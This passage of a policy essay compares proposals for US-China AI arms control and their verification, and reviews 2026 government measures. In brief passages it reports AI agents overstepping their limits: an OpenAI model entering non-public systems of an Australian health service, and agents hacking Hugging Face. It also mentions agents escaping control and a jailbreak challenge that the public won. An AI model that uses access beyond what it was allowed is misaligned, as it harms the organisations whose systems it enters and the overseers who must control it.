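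Keeping a company's strongest model unreleased serves the purpose of a diffusion limit, because followers cannot distil the model and people who might misuse it have no access unless someone steals it. But the company can still use the model to speed up its own research and extend its lead. *Keeping up with the GPTs* predicts that this effect will grow over the next few years. A frontier limit that covered only released models would not apply to such a model.

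China is strictly a follower, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's measure. It also depends on foreign hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at scale, and the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. Chip controls treat China as a newcomer on this basis.

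A frontier limit would have to treat China as a leader, because nobody can take away its models and its developers would probably catch up in about seven months if they stayed outside a freeze. But China is unlikely to accept a ceiling as an equal while the United States restricts its access to chips, and a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, much as a freeze on missiles would have in 1964. A diffusion limit on open weights would also need China's consent, because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

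## Proposals for AI agreements, compared by track

Published proposals for AI agreements differ on whether to treat China as a leader whose consent is needed or as a follower to hold back. They also differ on whether to limit training runs, the supply of chips or only military uses. No government has adopted any of them.

### Talks between the two leaders

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison published an early two-track plan, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argued that only the United States and China had the researchers, institutions and computing power to train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two countries a short time to agree on guidelines. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to meet privately that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic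 uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. Formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI would come later, followed eventually by an agency like the IAEA.

Kissinger and Allison did not say in their plan what either leader would give up. They rejected both a pause in AI development and a global regulator, because leading states would have to surrender sovereignty. They also expected verification to be hard, because inspectors can count nuclear weapons but advances in AI happen largely in people's minds. Their timetable is also a problem, because they thought AI was spreading too fast for long negotiations but left creating the agency for the longer run. Followers now need only months to catch up.

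### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang separate the two tracks more sharply. Hatz describes the strategy's parts as deterrence between rival states, nonproliferation against rogue actors, and a programme to make the United States more competitive. Deterrence is meant to stop any one state from gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Nonproliferation relies on securing chips and model weights and on technical safeguards against misuse.

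Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI, it sabotages the rival's project, for instance with a cyberattack on a data centre. Each expects the other to do this, so neither tries. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) treat MAIM as a form of arms control. But it needs no treaty, and without one there is no agreed cap or inspector, so each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

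The two halves of the strategy also require conflicting levels of security. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need enough protection to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage the work. Rivals can probably see and reach a frontier training run today because it needs many thousands of chips, but that may change if training comes to need fewer. In a world of mutual sabotage, they rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of war as high.

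The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on concealment. A hidden missile submarine makes a nuclear balance more stable because its owner need not fear a first strike, whereas a hidden data centre would make MAIM less stable because rivals could not stop the work inside.

Governments could reassure one another by leaving their data centres exposed to attack. Karl Mueller considers this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He thinks it would be hard for the United States, whose AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many redundant parts. Mueller also notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. An attack big enough to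 end a superpower's leading AI project would probably be hard to disguise, and the victim might retaliate.

### Offers of shared benefits

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz, member states under the proposal would commit to regulating frontier AI development at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members.

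The domestic regulation is a frontier limit, although each government would impose it on its own companies. The supply restriction is a diffusion limit, and it gives other states a reason to join. The offer of benefits resembles Article IV of the NPT but carries less risk of proliferation. A country that receives enrichment technology for peaceful purposes moves closer to a bomb, but a country can use an AI model over the internet without holding its weights. Some risk remains, because a user can still distil the model.

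Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose an "NPT+" that also combines control with shared benefits. According to Hatz, they see stability, risk management and the distribution of benefits as connected goals that all need some technical control. They warn that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a familiar complaint about the NPT.

China is the difficult case for any agreement that relies on controlling supply. If it joined, it would regulate its own developers, and its rivals would want a way to verify this. If it stayed out, the club would be withholding chips from a country that already trains models within months of the frontier. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead, as Moscow thought the Baruch Plan did.

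### One cap for every member

The most detailed proposal for a single regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore cover as many states as possible, with the United States and China in charge.

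The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

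These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the limits, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

Members would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each member would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

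Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of 20 H100s would break the rules whatever it was computing, as with uranium mines in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Unlike that plan, the draft would let companies keep what they own.

The limit of 16 fits the training cap. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. But better methods would shorten the time an undeclared cluster needs to reach the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP gives today. If the compute required falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *n* years the time is:

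2 years ÷ gⁿ

Scher and colleagues use a *g* of 3, which gives eight months after one year and less than three months after two. A *g* of 10 would give about ten weeks after one year and one week after two.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread a training run across many sites. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. They would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

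States that join could own and make AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stay out. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the others could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to military strikes on its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate for such strikes.

All members would face the same training cap, but the United States and China would have more power over the agreement. They would be the first two members of its executive council, which could amend the treaty without a vote of the treaty's other members. The restrictions on non-members are in effect a diffusion limit. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of their single regime, as the NPT, the IAEA's statute and START did for nuclear weapons.

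They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with a joint declaration, secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. Fujimoto and Benz likewise suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures could come first.

### A cartel that marks military AI

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject limits on AI itself. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions look alike and both are used almost everywhere. Inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, and no government would show these to a rival. For the same reason, they consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for general-purpose models.

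One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware, or require them to show how they reach decisions. Regular audits would check for these features. Outsiders would face stricter rules, and would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI or security guarantees from members.

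Rockets offer some precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Military planners then moved the missiles into hardened silos, while civilian agencies kept large liquid-fuelled launchers above ground. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though arms control was not the reason for them.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe recall that the American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are big buyers of AI, so they could set similar conditions on their purchases.

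A watermark, however, identifies only the systems that their owners choose to mark, and a government hiding a military project inside a commercial one would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states will be tempted to cheat, and think the cartel could work only if advantages gained in secret are small and short-lived. The cartel also would not stop a company from training a more powerful model or a terrorist from misusing an old one. It could make an arms race easier to monitor, but it is neither a frontier limit nor a diffusion limit in the usual sense.

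| Proposal | Limit on leaders | Limit on spread | What outsiders are offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | US-Chinese talks, with no figures | Each country keeps its companies from exporting risks | A place in a later global framework |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threat of sabotage | Security for chips and weights, safeguards against misuse | Nothing for rogue actors |
| Chips for Peace | Each member regulates its own developers | No chips for states that stay out | A share in AI's benefits |
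| Scher and colleagues | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and limits on research | The same cap, and no chips for non-members | Supervised chips if they join |
| AI cartel | Marks on military systems, but no cap | Stricter rules for non-members | Military AI and protection if they comply |

### What inspectors can count

Baker (2023), one of the works that Hatz reviews, used nuclear verification as a case study for AI treaties. Since then, most work on verifying AI agreements has focused on chips, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these few plants could record each AI chip when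 it is made and track it to a declared data centre.

The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could surely find more.

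Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes checks built into the chips, checks from outside them, and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Some can be explained briefly:

- **Cabling.** With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors can install slow cables that allow only the latter.
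- **Power.** Sensors show how much electricity the chips draw, which helps reveal work that the operator has not declared.
- **Repetition.** The operator declares every computation, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether the results match.

Inspectors might need to rerun only a small sample of an operator's records. Suppose the operator has falsified 5 percent of them and a rerun always exposes a false one. A random sample of 60 would catch the operator with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, whether there are a thousand records or a million. It would probably miss an operator who falsified only a handful.

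Checks built into the chips would be less intrusive than resident inspectors, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions need two to five years of development. Until then, their draft agreement gives inspectors continuous access to the chips and requires a chip to stay switched off if inspectors still cannot tell what it is doing.

Inspectors cannot count copies of a model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage devices, or better training methods, which may exist only in a few researchers' heads. No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, either. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutron emissions. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

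It is also easier to check that a data centre is not training a new model than to check what people are using an existing one for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could largely set aside the problem of monitoring use, because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is much weaker at the end of 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at leading labs.

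### Checking a leader and checking an abstainer

A leading state that accepts a cap has hundreds of thousands of chips in known places. Inspectors have to find out what those chips are running, and a rival's inspectors may learn valuable secrets in the process. A state that has promised to stay below a threshold may have few chips or none. Inspectors there don't need to look at anybody's programs, but they have to be confident that there is no undeclared cluster anywhere in the country.

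The difficulty of that search depends on how large a hidden site would have to be. In the low-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 working at half its top speed performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 7.7 × 10²¹ in 90 days. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the 90-day figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in that time. A data centre needs roughly a kilowatt of power for each H100.

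| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Can anyone find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 130 MW | Easily |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 13 MW | Probably |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 1.3 MW | Unclear |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | 0.13 MW | With difficulty |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard sites of each size are to find. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A cheater could also use a quarter of the chips and take a year.

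Satellites alone could therefore probably expose a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴. The smaller run can be done with 130 chips. Smaller or unknown owners hold 3.4 million chips, and one in every ten thousand of those would be 340, more than twice the number needed.

The search also gets harder every year. If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP now and *g* is 10, it will need 10²⁵ next year, and the hidden site will need only 1,300 chips instead of 13,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the required compute falls. They expect tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones to hold up much better, since inspectors check each chip individually. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ignores legal and political obstacles, so real enforcement would probably fail sooner.

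The eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten focus on declared sites. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for satellite surveillance, but only three would restrict exports of AI chips. This emphasis suits a frontier limit better than a diffusion limit.

Work on export controls helps to fill the gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to check whether a chip is still with its buyer. An exporter can inspect a data centre by video, or ask the buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere could not do. The exporter can also send a signal from a trusted server and time the chip's reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. The timing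 method reveals nothing about the buyer's work, and governments could later use it to monitor an AI agreement.

Checking where chips are is enough only while an abstaining country has few of them. Many countries will want large data centres to run ordinary AI services, and chips that run models can usually train them too. Inspectors would then have to check how the chips are used, much as they would in a leading country. The IAEA has a similar problem with states that enrich uranium for power reactors, but far more countries will want data centres than have ever wanted enrichment plants.

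A leader can cheat by using a secret site and a declared one together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a state that develops better methods on a small secret cluster and then uses them on its large declared one. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code and data of the declared run. But if the state also trained its model in secret, checks on declared chips would not detect this. A cap on leaders therefore also needs some of the searching that a diffusion limit requires.

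### How an agreement would end

Finke looked at how nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. Some expire on a fixed date and most let members withdraw, but none defines what would count as achieving its purpose. This omission matters more for AI. A cap on warheads can last indefinitely with little loss, but a cap on AI training also holds back useful applications, so most of its supporters expect to lift it one day.

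Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed limits, including a safety research field with years of proven success and strong controls on misuse. Such conditions are hard to write precisely. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. A rule based on the absence of AI accidents would be easier to apply, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could arrange an accident.

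Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. One drawback of a fixed date is that companies that expect the cap to expire can prepare to race once it does.

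Members could also withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events, which the NPT also accepts as grounds for withdrawal. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a state outside the agreement started building one at that speed, a member that gave notice the same day would be free of the cap just as the outsider was ready to train. The member would also already have data centres of its own.

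The calculation allows no time for discovering the project. If the member noticed the project after two months, it would still be under the cap for two months after the outsider's data centre opened. With the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues require, the outsider would have an eight-month head start even if the member noticed at once.

Scher and colleagues can accept the longer period because they do not expect members to respond to an outsider by racing it. Their draft relies on denying the outsider chips and, as a last resort, destroying its data centre. The draft also requires a withdrawing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, but a government that believed it was falling behind would have strong reason to ignore that clause.

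Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict growth in an outsider's computing power. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. How long a frontier limit can bind its members therefore depends partly on how well a diffusion limit holds back outsiders.

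## What governments have done so far about frontier AI and its spread

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to any limits on their most capable AI models. Each government has restricted, or proposed to restrict, what its own companies may send abroad.

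| Measure | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US "diffusion rule", with chip quotas for most countries | January 2025, withdrawn in May 2025 | Diffusion limit |
| Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | May 2026 | Aim of a diffusion limit, without rules |
| US order on foreign access to two Anthropic models | June 2026, partly lifted | Diffusion limit |
| US-Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Confidence-building measure |
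| Chinese export controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026, draft | Diffusion limit |
| US licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 | Diffusion limit |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | 19 November 2026 | Promise about use, without verification |

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software. The company did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. The group later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US and Chinese governments had last met about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and MacCarthy and Schonander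 (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point in efforts to restart talks.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks after the announcement. David Lawder of Reuters reported that their delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep such groups from getting hold of the models.

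This looks like a repeat of the 1960s, when the superpowers agreed to keep the bomb from others before they limited any of their own missiles. But only the American side announced the aim. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing came closer to stating that aim in September, when it referred to jointly preventing the misuse of AI in its account of the next summit.

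Another difference is that the NPT is aimed at states, while Bessent's protocol, like UN Resolution 1540, concerns criminals and terrorists. Neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will stop third countries from building strong models, and both want those countries as customers. Bessent spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI and then rolling them out to the world. Chinese developers publish their models partly so that companies abroad will build on them.

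Those published models are the largest gap in any such protocol. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, and the United States does not restrict open-weight models either. An agreement that left them out would work only until one of them caught up. Barry estimates that this takes six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that made Mythos alarming. MacCarthy and Schonander still advise the United States not to press China on this in the talks. They expect China to see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and it would also contradict Washington's support for open models.

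The American government acted alone in June. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order restricted finished models rather than the chips used to train them, and it shut out allies as well as rivals.

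### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

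Trump and Xi approved the idea that week. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same two things but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

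Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said he wants both sides to have the same understanding of two kinds of risk, AI agents that escape control and non-state actors.

EconoTimes also describes an incident that could have tested such a channel. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, staff there would see an intrusion by an American company's software and have to guess whether it was deliberate.

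A warning through the channel would help only as far as the recipient believed it. Suppose Chinese officials think at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90 percent of real accidents, and would falsely claim an accident in 30 percent of attacks. When a message arrives, the chance of an accident is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

If no message arrives, the chance that it was an accident falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 percent. Once the channel exists, silence becomes evidence of an attack. That is dangerous if Washington is silent because the company hadn't noticed what its model was doing, or hadn't told the government. If Washington would claim an accident just as often after an attack, Beijing would learn nothing from the message.

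### Has the dialogue met?

The two countries have held at least one round, if the New York talks count. China's commerce ministry called those talks the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That explains why the September agreement referred to a "next" round.

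It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the round. The leaders then met for about an hour, with trade, Iran and farm exports also on Trump's list (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither the Chinese account of that meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks the next day mentioned a session of AI officials. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round.

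### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Back in Washington, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at others only to major military actions or operations. A small drone that chose its own target would break the broader commitment but probably not the narrower one.

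China's published account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That could cover military decisions, but it is not a commitment about them. In 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

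The promise would also be very hard to check because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, no government would show a rival how its military AI works. Even if one did, an officer who approved every recommendation within a second would still technically be involved in the decision.

### Why this is not yet arms control

Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. They would not hold back either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. The promise on military decisions goes a little further because it concerns what a government may do with AI, but it doesn't limit how capable anyone's AI may become.

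Both governments have reasons to stop there. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's current five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Bessent puts the responsibility for slowing down on companies. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools, he blamed OpenAI's management and said AI companies could slow their research whenever they liked, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report.

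MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay this modest. They want specialists from both countries to share methods for testing models and reducing particular risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, without either side giving anything up in return. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each government would have kept humans in control of its weapons whatever the other did. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including modest constraints on American capabilities and probably some on China's.

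MacCarthy and Schonander's version is much more likely to happen, but it can only produce restraint that each side already wants for its own reasons. A government that would slow its developers only if its rival did the same needs a bargain, as the parties to New START did, and MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly rule one out. Their argument about who should attend is better supported. The Geneva meeting in 2024 drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In 2026 the leading officials were better matched, but Bessent and He both handle trade, so AI is discussed alongside tariffs.

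Chinese specialists have also recommended starting small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a broad agreement unrealistic and suggests exchanges on testing, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports similar work but says China would not accept a passive role under rules set by the United States alone. Neither speaks for the government. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) indicates that Beijing officially presents the talks as a way to advance AI as well as to manage its risks.

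### American chip rules

Washington's controls on chips are older than the talks and far more concrete. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended controls to almost the whole world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

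| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 chips of the H100 class per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other states under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

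A tier 2 government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington, and a single buyer could import up to about 1,700 chips a year outside the quota. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted published weights. The threshold would have risen if someone published a model trained with more compute, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download.

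The quotas were much too high to stop a country from reaching a threshold comparable to a first bomb. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 50,000 of them can perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, almost a hundred times what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The 1,700 chips outside the quota could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, three times what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The rule would mainly have kept the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, and made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through intermediaries.

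The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The second complaint resembles India's objection to the NPT, although India could argue over the treaty's text before refusing to sign, whereas the US government wrote the diffusion rule's tiers on its own.

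China stayed under the older controls, which have loosened in one respect. Chinese companies can now buy Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, under licence, and Washington had approved about ten buyers by May 2026. Bessent said in November that the companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 1,300 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The controls keep Chinese companies a step behind the best American hardware, however advanced that hardware becomes, but a rule designed to keep China below some dangerous level of AI would hardly allow these sales.

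The newest rule targets computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to these companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

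Its effect could be large. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this rented computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But rentals will be harder to police than sales. Timing a chip's reply to a signal can show that the chip is still in, for example, Malaysia, but not who is renting it. Inspectors would need the data centre's customer records, and a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a partner with another name.

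### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

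The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model on computers abroad. It would not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so they could still distil it. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

The draft simplifies licensing for new open-source exports but does not exempt them completely. If the final version applies this to model weights, Beijing could stop a dangerous model before its developer published it. Officials might not use that power, because China gains influence abroad from its open models.

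The United States mostly restricts the hardware needed to train a model, while China would restrict the transfer of finished technology. Each is protecting something the other might want, and neither country's rules depend on the other's cooperation.

### China as both peer and newcomer

The United States treats China in the dialogue as the world's second AI power, whose cooperation it needs, while using its chip rules to hold China back. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not have this conflict, because both superpowers belonged to it and refused supplies to other states. In an AI equivalent, American and Chinese officials would agree on which chips and models to withhold from third parties.

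American officials see no contradiction between staying ahead of China in AI and cooperating with it on safety. Bessent considers a lead over China of the utmost importance, and calls it the best defence against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He also thinks China is willing to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead, and doubts there would be talks if China led. McGuire also wants tighter chip controls and cooperation on safety.

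Beijing has long accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese technology. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which is hard to reconcile with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that took effect the same day. Cai argues that the more each country relies on a technological lead for its security, the less secure both may become. Bessent may also be right that the American lead got China to negotiate, but a country that negotiates because it is behind has a reason to delay any limit until it has caught up.

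There is a precedent for pursuing both policies at once. Throughout the SALT talks, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union still signed SALT I, but it built its own missiles, so the embargo did not determine how many launchers it had when it negotiated.

Washington can keep its chip policy separate from its talks with China as long as the talks set no limits. That would be very difficult if the two governments began negotiating a cap on how much training compute each may use, because the chip rules already restrict China's access to compute. China would probably want access to chips in exchange for accepting a cap. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a similar trade, in which China would get more powerful chips for restricting its open models, and Congress has been moving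 towards tighter chip controls.

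## Does AI governance need two tracks? The argument and its objections

The United States has chip rules that treat China as a follower and a dialogue that treats it as a peer, but nobody designed the two to work together. The argument for setting up two tracks deliberately has four steps:

1. The strongest AI systems pose dangers that, for now, only their developers can create.
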